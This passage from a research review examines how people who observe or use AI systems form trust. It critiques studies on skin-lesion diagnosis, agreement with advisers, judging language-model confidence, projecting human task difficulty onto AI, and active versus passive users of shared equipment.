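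Participants also received one of five packages of 15 cases, in random order. Every package contained a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one and a very unconfident one. It also contained cases with conflicting cues, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. The researchers drew the other nine cases at random but made sure that each package had at least one melanoma that the AI caught, one that it missed, one harmless mole that it cleared and one that it wrongly flagged. The AI's accuracy therefore differed between packages.

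For every case, participants rated trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. The tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus on top of their £7.20 payment. The bonus gave people a reason to try without rewarding high or low trust, but they couldn't find out the diagnoses by trying harder.

### Ratings that barely moved

Average ratings of trust and trustworthiness were both about 70, and average estimated accuracy was 72. Because people rated trust and trustworthiness almost identically, the researchers merged them into a single measure of trust.

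Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve with experience but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the session, and this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The researchers also tried to model calibration case by case but couldn't get reliable estimates, so the finding rests mainly on how little trust changed. The counting and error-correcting models of learning would predict a small change, because both require information about whether each decision was a success.

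Surprisingly, people whose introduction demonstrated the AI's weaknesses trusted its predictions slightly more than people who saw no examples (73 against 67 points), and rated the AI about six points more accurate. The researchers' candour may have reassured them, or they may have felt better informed. The effects of positive and negative examples did not detectably differ.

The case package seemed to matter more, explaining 6.4% of the variation in trust. The researchers then repeated the analysis using the distance between each person's trust and a benchmark of the AI's performance, for each of six benchmarks. On average, the package explained 30.6% of the variation in these distances. The researchers concluded that participants "seem to pick up on differences" in prediction quality between packages.

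### Why distance can vary when trust doesn't

Suppose everyone gives every prediction a 70. Those whose package is 60% accurate will be 10 points off, and those whose package is 73% accurate will be 3 points off. The package then explains all of the variation in distance, even though nobody has noticed how good the AI is.

Real participants differ from one another, so the effect would be weaker. In the actual data, the package averages had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while ratings from people who saw the same package had a standard deviation of 12.2. The package therefore accounts for 3.2² / (3.2² + 12.2²), or 6.4%, of the variation in trust. The next table keeps the standard deviation of 12.2 between people but assumes that every package gets the same average rating of 70. The benchmark values are invented. Recall is the share of melanomas that the AI caught.

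| Benchmark | Values in the five packages | Package's share of variation in trust | In distance, counting over and under separately | In distance, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60%, 67%, 73%, 73%, 80% | 0% | 28% | 3% |
| Recall | 40%, 60%, 67%, 80%, 88% | 0% | 70% | 39% |

The result depends heavily on whether being 10 points too high counts as different from being 10 points too low. The researchers probably ignored direction, because the difference between the low-information and limitations groups was significant for only three of the six benchmarks. If they had kept direction, they would have subtracted the same number from everyone who saw a given package, and the differences between introductions would have been the same whichever benchmark they used.

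If direction doesn't count, a benchmark that varies widely can produce a figure near 30%, but modest differences in accuracy between packages can't. The published pattern fits this. For trust, the package explained much more than average when the benchmark was recall, precision (the share of the AI's melanoma verdicts that were right) or the F1 score, which combines the two. Each of these depends on only some of the 15 cases, so a single case can shift it a long way. Observers also can't work out recall without knowing which moles were melanomas. So the jump from 6.4% to 30.6% is poor evidence that people noticed how good the AI was.

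The 6.4% is better evidence because it shows that some packages earned higher ratings than others. But the packages also displayed different reliability scores, and participants may have trusted the AI more when those scores were higher. Comparing the five package averages could test whether trust rose with accuracy, but with only five points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant. Testing whether people gave higher ratings to the individual predictions that were correct would be more informative, and anyone could do this because the data are public.

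Participants' average trust didn't differ significantly from the average accuracy they encountered, whichever introduction they had received. The researchers suspect that this apparent match was chance. People may well settle around 70 on a slider when they have a mildly favourable opinion of almost anything.

The comparison is even harder to interpret for the 30-item trust questionnaire, because its average of 0.73 comes from answers on a five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that adjusts trust while people use an AI. Every session began in a state of "under-trust" before the first exchange because of how the system scaled its two estimates. *CRiDiT* warns that a gap between trust and performance may reflect incompatible measurements as much as a real mismatch.

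Organisational psychologists have argued about such scores for decades, for example when using the gap between the job people want and the job they have to predict their satisfaction. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, points out that a difference can't contain any information beyond its two parts, and recommends analysing the parts separately. In data on job satisfaction, doing so nearly tripled the variation explained. In the skin-lesion study, the equivalent would be to predict trust from accuracy:

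trust = c + k × accuracy

k is the number of points trust rises for each one-point rise in accuracy, so if k is 0, trust does not depend on accuracy. Researchers who subtract accuracy from trust before the analysis are in effect assuming that k is 1, even though they want to find out its value.

A distance score also can't show why trust and accuracy match. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes an older standard from automation research: trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who rates everything 70 and happens to be shown a 70% accurate AI has a distance of zero but doesn't meet this standard.

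### Agreement in place of the answer

People who can't check an algorithm may still have an opinion about the case, and can notice whether the algorithm shares it. This can be a sensible guide. In a two-choice task, suppose the observer would be right a proportion a of the time and the algorithm is right a proportion b of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

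a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) uses this formula to show what someone could learn from agreement alone. The table applies it to algorithms that are 90% and 60% reliable.

| Observer's own accuracy | Agreement with 90% algorithm | Agreement with 60% algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
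| 87% | 80% | 57% | 22 points |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 40% | 42% | 48% | −6 points |

An observer who is right 87% of the time, as the flanker participants were, could tell the two algorithms apart fairly well by how often each agrees with the observer's own answers. An observer who is guessing would learn nothing from agreement, and one who does worse than chance would prefer the worse algorithm. Unless the observer is always right, judging by agreement also makes any algorithm that is right more than half the time look less accurate than it is.

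Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use agreement in this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, decided which had more, and said how confident they were. They then heard the opinion of one of several "advisers", each with a photograph and a recorded human voice, and gave a final answer. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials. Participants rated the advisers every two blocks.

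In the first experiment, with 46 people, advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time, independently of the participant. People trusted the accurate advisers more, and feedback did not detectably change this. In the group without feedback, the effect on its own fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), which isn't surprising with 23 people and a gap in agreement of only about eight points.

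The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied how often an adviser agreed with the participant separately from how often the adviser was right. In ten typical trials, a participant would be right on seven and wrong on three. One adviser agreed with an average of 5.5 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones, and so was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Another agreed with 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the wrong ones, which reversed the two percentages. Of the other two advisers, one was high on both measures and one was low on both.

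| Group | Effect of agreement on trust | Effect of accuracy on trust |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | F = 5.62, p = 0.02 | F = 21.36, p < 0.001 |
| Without feedback | F = 18.91, p < 0.001 | F < 1 |

Without feedback, people trusted advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their trust ratings. Accuracy did affect their behaviour, as accurate advisers shifted people's confidence slightly more than inaccurate ones (F = 4.09, p = 0.05), but agreement again had the larger effect. Even with feedback, people trusted advisers somewhat more for agreeing with them.

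Pescetelli and Yeung think people give more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer. This would explain the slight effect of accuracy on trust, because confident answers are more often right, and an adviser who contradicts them is more often wrong. To test this, they created three advisers with the same accuracy (70%) and the same overall rate of agreement (58%). The first tended to agree when the participant was confident, the second tended to agree when the participant was unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. Without feedback, people rated the first adviser highest, significantly above the third but not significantly above the second (one-tailed p = 0.07). With feedback, they trusted the second most. This evidence for confidence weighting is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that agreement increases trust.

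Unlike observers, these participants gave an answer before hearing each opinion and could use that opinion to improve it. The arithmetic of agreement applies to anyone who forms a view of the case, even if they don't act on it. But the size of the effect may differ for observers, because committing to an answer makes disagreement obvious, and an observer may never decide what they think. The opinions also came from humans, which may matter less because Herold and colleagues found that people reacted similarly to the records of AI and human forecasters.

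Observers who know little about the subject would learn least from an algorithm's agreement with them. The participants in Roeder's experiment with real and AI-generated faces, for example, did little better than guess. The skin-lesion participants had learned the rule of thumb for melanoma and may have compared the AI's scores with their own impressions. Ventura and colleagues didn't ask for those impressions, so we can't tell from their data whether agreement raised trust. In a later study, researchers could ask half of the observers to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would also test whether agreement affects trust more when observers have committed to a view.

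### Judging an answer by how it sounds

When the algorithm is a language model, people can often also judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Those who saw GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answer difficult multiple-choice questions then chose an answer themselves, with the model's help. The 101 people who saw GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions were observers, because they only judged its answers. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

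Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between that confidence and the share that were correct, so 0 is perfect. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

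| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The people who only observed had a calibration error almost as low as the model's, but were barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. We could not have seen this from calibration error alone. AUC also avoids the main weakness of the distances in the skin-lesion study, because anyone who gives every answer a 70 gets an AUC of 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy.

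The researchers conclude that people overestimate language models. Part of the overestimation may come from how they chose the questions. To cover all levels of model confidence evenly, they included many questions that the models often got wrong. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. A participant who expected about 85% would have looked overconfident in the experiment despite being right about the model in general. The low AUC is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because the model's own confidence had a much higher AUC on the same questions.

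In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how the model presented its answers. People were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

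People evidently respond to wording, so Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those where a model with low confidence had said it wasn't sure. The AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. They chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results from the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

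The multiple-choice participants could recognise doubtful answers more often, but this didn't help them answer more questions correctly because they didn't know enough to correct them. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Some AI systems also show their reasoning, which observers can check even if they don't know the answer. Someone who spots a flaw in the reasoning may still trust the system, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately measures whether people detect errors in a model's reasoning, agree with its verdict, and would trust it with similar judgments.

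Honest wording can only be as informative to observers as the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews several ways of measuring that confidence and finds that the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Even an observer who knew the model's confidence exactly would face the same trade-off when deciding which answers to believe.

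## What do observers infer about tasks they have not seen?

An observer can treat an algorithm's record as a sample and use it to estimate how well the algorithm will do on more tasks of the same kind. To predict how it will do on a different kind of task, the observer also needs a theory of what makes tasks hard for the algorithm. For example, the DeepMind model's record on hurricane tracks can't show how well it will predict a storm's strength.

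People can predict reasonably well how someone will do on one task from how they did on another. A pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add, and a pupil who can't add will struggle with quadratics. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tests whether people make the same inferences about AI.

### One scale of ability and one of difficulty

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, an observer ranks all agents on a single scale of ability and all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. Abler agents do at least as well on every task, and no agent does better on a harder task than on an easier one. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. (The formal condition for failures has its inequality printed the wrong way round, but the standard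 test-scoring models that Dreyfuss and Raux cite fit the version in words.)

These assumptions suit school tests. The trouble starts when observers use human difficulty to judge a machine, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the observer knows what is hard for the AI. If λ is 1, the observer assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

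An invented example shows how a single error can then lower an observer's trust too much. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that an algorithm is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak. A strong algorithm would get 98% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak one would get 70% and 30% right. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the observer expects 81% accuracy overall. The algorithm does get 81% of tasks right, but it is equally accurate on easy and hard ones.

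The observer now sees the algorithm fail an easy task. A strong algorithm fails easy tasks 2% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the algorithm is strong falls from 80% to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.060), or 21%. The table compares this observer with one who ignores how hard tasks are for humans. The second observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the algorithm is 89% accurate on everything and a 20% chance that it is 50% accurate.

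| What the observer sees | Projecting difficulty: expected accuracy overall | Projecting difficulty: expected accuracy on hard tasks | Ignoring difficulty: expected accuracy on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 81% | 70% | 81% |
| Success on an easy task | 83% | 72% | 84% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% | 76% | 84% |
| Failure on a hard task | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| Failure on an easy task | 58% | 41% | 68% |

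Any failure should somewhat lower an uncertain observer's estimate of the algorithm's accuracy. But when the failed task is easy, projection lowers the estimate by another ten points, and the observer ends up expecting 41% accuracy on hard tasks when the actual accuracy is 81%.

Watching more easy tasks makes this worse. An observer who sees an algorithm succeed on 81 of 100 easy tasks will be practically certain that it is weak, because a strong one would have made about two errors instead of 19. They will expect 30% accuracy on hard tasks, however many more easy ones they watch.

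### Mathematics questions that were hard only for people

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong, with about 42 answers per question. They also gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5.

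ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success rate had no detectable relationship with how difficult people found the questions. It got roughly a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, even among questions that almost every adult answered correctly.

Next, 222 people predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person and 911 predicted ChatGPT's. Each participant tried ten questions and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accuracy. Those judging ChatGPT had seen it write a cover letter and explain wormholes, but not answer any of the test questions.

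For each percentage point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, participants expected people's success rate to fall by 0.67 points and ChatGPT's by 0.32 points. On average, they expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. These estimates were too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that it also reflects a belief that machines are better at mathematics. They note that the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans had a slope of 0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT. But estimates that average near 100% can't have a steep slope, so the slopes would be similar even if people reasoned differently about humans and ChatGPT.

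### What one success or failure changed

In the next part of the experiment, 231 participants judged a person and 809 judged ChatGPT. They estimated the chance of success on one of the hardest questions, learned how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different question that was either very easy or very hard, and then revised their estimate.

As the model predicts, observers raised their estimates more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. The size of each difference is approximately the fitted effect of difficulty multiplied by the difficulty gap between the easy and hard questions.

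| Agent | Extra rise when the success was on a hard question | Extra fall when the failure was on an easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 points | 11 points |
| ChatGPT | 13 points | 5 points |

The larger effect for successes is weaker evidence for projection than its size suggests. Everyone was predicting performance on a hard question, so a success on another hard question was relevant simply because the two were similar. Someone with no notion of general ability would react the same way. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, because it would make failing a hard question more damaging than failing an easy one. The failure result is therefore the better test of the theory, but the effect was small, and its significance for ChatGPT became borderline once the researchers adjusted for initial estimates.

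Asking observers to predict performance on an easy question would have separated the two explanations for how they respond to successes. Success on a hard question should still raise those predictions more than success on an easy one if observers infer general ability, but less if they rely on similarity. Raux (2023) explains in *Human learning about AI performance*, the plan registered before the experiment, that the researchers left out these predictions to reduce the number of participants needed and because estimates for easy questions were already above 90%, which left little room for them to rise.

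### Sixty rounds of delegation

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that projection can persist even as people gain experience with an AI. Suppose a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI gives it only the hard tasks, where it beats people. The manager concludes that the AI is more capable than people and must beat them on easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than people on the tasks it gets, the manager stops using it altogether. Such a manager never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that is the best choice.

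The researchers tested this with people who used an AI as well as watching it. Participants sent each of 60 mathematics problems, half easy for people and half hard, to either a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Some participants were given an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed. Others were given a "black box" described without human traits, because the researchers expected this description to weaken projection.

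The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best choice was therefore to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. Among 117 participants, 55% of the Morgan group made this choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group (p = 0.046). In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group (p = 0.016).

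These 117 people were a second sample. In the registered plan, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (2024), Raux called for 300 to 320 participants and predicted both results. The first sample, of 309 people, showed the predicted difference in using the AI for everything but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they repeated the experiment with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school". The evidence that a less human-like AI leads to better decisions therefore comes from the smaller, later sample.

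Someone might also have reasons other than projection to choose the AI for everything. A participant who split the easy problems evenly would see 15 human answers and 15 AI answers. In samples that small, the AI would do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time by luck. Choosing the AI for everything would also lower the average score only slightly, from 14.4 correct answers out of 20 with the best choice to 13.2.

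Participants' average estimates after the 60 rounds raise a further doubt.

| Problems | Humans' actual accuracy | AI's actual accuracy | Morgan group's estimate for humans | Morgan group's estimate for AI | Black-box group's estimate for humans | Black-box group's estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 66% | 72% | 71% | 69% | 61% |
| Hard | 23% | 66% | 48% | 70% | 42% | 65% |

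Before the rounds, the Morgan group expected the AI to do about ten points better on easy problems than on hard ones. Afterwards they expected almost no difference, so on average they had stopped assuming that problems harder for people are also harder for the AI. They rated the AI about level with people on easy problems, while the black-box group rated it lower. The human-like presentation may have worked mainly by raising confidence in the AI. Adjusting for initial beliefs did not shrink its effect, but this adjustment doesn't account for the difference in confidence that remained at the end.

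In the first sample, people who rated the AI higher on easy problems also tended to rate it higher on hard ones. By the end, this link was stronger in the Morgan group, with a coefficient of 0.26 against 0.07. That fits the theory that human-like features encourage people to infer one ability from another, but the difference between the coefficients is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.09).

### Car seats and baby food

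People might also project human standards other than difficulty onto algorithms. In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people react to mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it errs, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question.

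The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges. In each pair, two users had asked essentially the same question and received useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. For example, one parent who asked for the best car seat got advice on where to install one, while another got advice on baby food. Separate groups of parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way.

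In the main experiment, 905 people who had children or were expecting or trying for a baby watched Dewey answer five of other users' questions. Everyone saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were more understandable mistakes for 451 people and stranger ones for the other 454. After each answer, participants estimated Dewey's accuracy and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

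After the first strange mistake, participants' estimates of accuracy were about 14 points lower than after an understandable one, and their trust was about 0.8 points lower. Over both mistakes, the total fall in estimated accuracy was 80% larger when the mistakes were strange, and the total fall in trust was 75% larger. When participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others (p = 0.005). In the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw strange mistakes asked Dewey a question, compared with 3.3% of the others (p = 0.045), but these were only about six and 15 people.

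The answers in each pair had the same median usefulness, but the understandable mistake averaged higher in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers adjusted for usefulness, so this difference probably explains little of the effect.

It is harder to tell whether the participants were wrong to react as they did. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that strange mistakes are weak evidence of Dewey's quality, because most of its answers are useful and it doesn't judge similarity as people do. But participants didn't know how good Dewey was, and a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse than one that confuses two questions about car seats. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots to see whether those that make stranger mistakes also make more mistakes overall.

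### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how observers generalise across many subjects, not only mathematics. They define the human generalisation function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, physics and logic puzzles.

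For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Success on a question about a sitcom, for example, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those as the survey went on. On 492 new pairs, BERT had an AUC of 0.81 for predicting which ones changed people's estimates. A rule based only on whether the answer was correct scored 0.60, so people's inferences depended on what the questions were about.

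BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a basic colour question was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Dreyfuss and Raux's model would predict this, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such examples don't always hold.

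These inferences were often wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were much better at this kind of prediction when judging people than when judging models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people also predicted other people's choices more accurately than an AI's.

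### Why larger models did worse when errors were costly

A more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge where it will succeed. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first is always right if people use it only for arithmetic, but the second will fail on every single-variable calculus problem if people trust it with all mathematics.

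To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared eight models from 2023, including GPT-4 and much smaller ones. They used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs instead of asking people about each model. A model scored well if these estimates matched which questions it got right and wrong. For cautious users, they gave much more weight to a model's wrong answers.

| Confidence a user needs before relying on the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
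|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models create false confidence. A model that is right more often gives observers more successes to generalise from, so they may expect it to succeed on questions it gets wrong.

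However, the 99% scores do not show that GPT-4 would cause more harm. The researchers divided each model's score by the largest value that model could have reached, which removes the effect of its error rate. At the 99% threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt the model's wrong answers. By that measure, people would be a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, and people accepted answers in proportion to their confidence, they would accept about 12 of GPT-4's errors and 37 of Alpaca's.

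The differences at 99% are also small, and the researchers estimated them from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is of historical interest. The finding that people generalise selectively from one answer to another doesn't depend on the ranking, though people may generalise differently now that they have more experience with AI.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction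 but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies.

Biswas and colleagues' suggestion that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task seems too strict. Some carry-over is sensible if systems that are good at grammar also tend to be better at planning trips. Whether a carry-over of three or four points in ten is too much depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated across real systems, which an experiment with one simulated AI can't show.

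### When human difficulty is a good guide

Projecting human difficulty onto an AI misleads observers only where a task's difficulty differs for people and the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection a bias, because someone who knows little about an AI may have no better basis for a guess. It also makes learning faster. Estimating an 80% success rate to within ten points takes about 60 decisions, so an observer who kept a separate record for each of ten kinds of task would need about 600. An observer who assumed a single underlying ability could learn from far fewer, but might be wrong about some of the tasks.

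The usefulness of projection depends on the system as well as the subject. In the paper's appendix, projection would have worked fairly well for Google's Bard, a 2023 chatbot. Bard became less accurate as the mathematics questions became harder for people, by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of difficulty, which is almost exactly the slope that participants expected of ChatGPT. Their estimates would have been too high overall for Bard, but right about which questions it was more likely to fail. GPT-4 did so well on these questions that there was little pattern to find.

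Later studies also find tasks where difficulty for people does not match difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examines language models that grade short written answers. It finds that models did not reliably do badly on the items where human graders disagreed, and it warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept, such as metaphor, but fail to recognise examples of it, which would be easy for people who understood the concept.

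Asking a language model which questions people will find hard doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating difficulty, and that the models' estimates tended to match one another instead of students' results.

Observers would make better inferences if they reasoned from how the system works. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared people and language models on Japanese quiz questions. The models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry of its own, while people did about as well either way. An observer could check for an entry before deciding how far to trust a model's answer, even without knowing the correct answer or how many people would get it right.

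## Do observers form trust differently from users?

Much of the evidence on how trust changes, including the experiments by Guo and Yang and by Strickland and colleagues, comes from people who were using an automated aid. It applies to observers only if people form trust in much the same way when they watch a machine as when they use it. The most direct comparison comes from experiments in which two people sat at one computer and only one could touch the controls.

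### One person at the controls

In *Understanding active and passive users*, Montague and Xu (2012) studied active users, who controlled the equipment, and passive users, who watched them. A patient is a passive user while a doctor works at a computer, and so is a pilot while a colleague flies the plane. The equipment sometimes worked normally and was sometimes hard to use or unreliable. An exploratory analysis suggested that passive users judged the equipment by how well it worked and by how the active user interacted with it.

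Montague, Lee and Xu (2015) ran four experiments for the US Air Force with pairs made up of an active and a passive user, described in *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems*. Each pair shared a screen showing three tasks at once. They had to respond to lights and dials, keep a moving target centred with a joystick, and run eight pumps to hold the liquid in two tanks at the right level. Only the active user could touch the keyboard and joystick. The passive user could watch and talk, and the experimenters told both partners to share the planning and decisions equally.

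Every pair did three six-minute trials, in an order that varied between pairs. One trial was normal. In the hard trial, the lights and dials needed more frequent responses and the target moved faster and less predictably. In the low-reliability trial, some of the pumps were out of control, so nobody could keep one of the tanks at the right level. After each trial, the partners filled in questionnaires separately.

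| Experiment | Pairs analysed | What it added | Difference in average trust between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | An open question about reasons for trust | None detected |
| 2 | 24 | Heart and skin recordings | None reported |
| 3 | 33 | Surveys of personality and computer experience | None detected |
| 4 | 27 | Pictures chosen to change people's mood | None reported |

In all four experiments, people trusted the equipment less when it was unreliable. In the first, trust varied clearly with the type of trial (F = 11.85, p < 0.001) but not detectably with the person's role. In the third, passive users gave higher average ratings than active users in every type of trial, but the differences weren't significant. With 33 pairs, a standard paired comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about half a standard deviation or larger. The experiment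 could therefore have missed a moderate difference in trust between passive and active users.

Partners may also have given similar ratings because they influenced each other. In the second experiment, Montague and colleagues calculated 11 measures of how closely the partners' heart and skin signals moved together. On three of these measures, pairs with more similar signals also gave more similar trust ratings (p = 0.008 to 0.040). None of the three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0045.

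Partners could also have influenced each other through mood. Xu (2016), in *Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology*, used software to analyse facial expressions and found that partners had similar levels of positive emotion and affected each other's emotion from moment to moment. In the fourth of the Air Force experiments, people who felt more positive after a trial also trusted the technology more. A cheerful partner might therefore increase a passive user's trust. But two people looking at the same screen also have the same reasons to feel pleased or annoyed, and the link between mood and trust is only a correlation.

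### Different reasons for similar ratings

Users and observers could give similar ratings for different reasons. In the third experiment, Montague and colleagues looked for what predicted a person's trust in the technology. The possible predictors included each person's computer anxiety, gender and general tendency to trust technology, as well as how much the pair talked and how well it did on each task. They fitted models with every combination of the predictors and kept those that fitted best for their size. The table shows the predictors that appeared in every model they kept and had a clear direction.

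| | Active users trusted the technology more if | Passive users trusted the technology more if |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | They were less anxious about computers; they were male | The pair talked less; the pair did better at the joystick task |
| Later trials | The equipment was reliable; they were male | The equipment was reliable; the task wasn't hard |

Montague and colleagues conclude that disposition matters more for active users' trust, while passive users' trust depends more on how their partner interacts with them and with the technology. This is reasonable, because someone who can't try the controls has to learn about them in another way, most obviously from the person who can.

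The evidence for it is weak, though. The first-trial analysis had 33 people in each role and 14 usable predictors, which allow more than 16,000 combinations. Searching that many can easily pick out a predictor or two by chance. The researchers also analysed the two roles separately and didn't test whether any predictor mattered significantly more in one than in the other.

Passive users whose pair talked more trusted the technology less, but this does not necessarily mean that passive users depend on communication. Talking may have drawn their attention to the technology's faults, but partners probably also talk more when something is going wrong. In that case, the trouble would explain both the talking and the lower trust.

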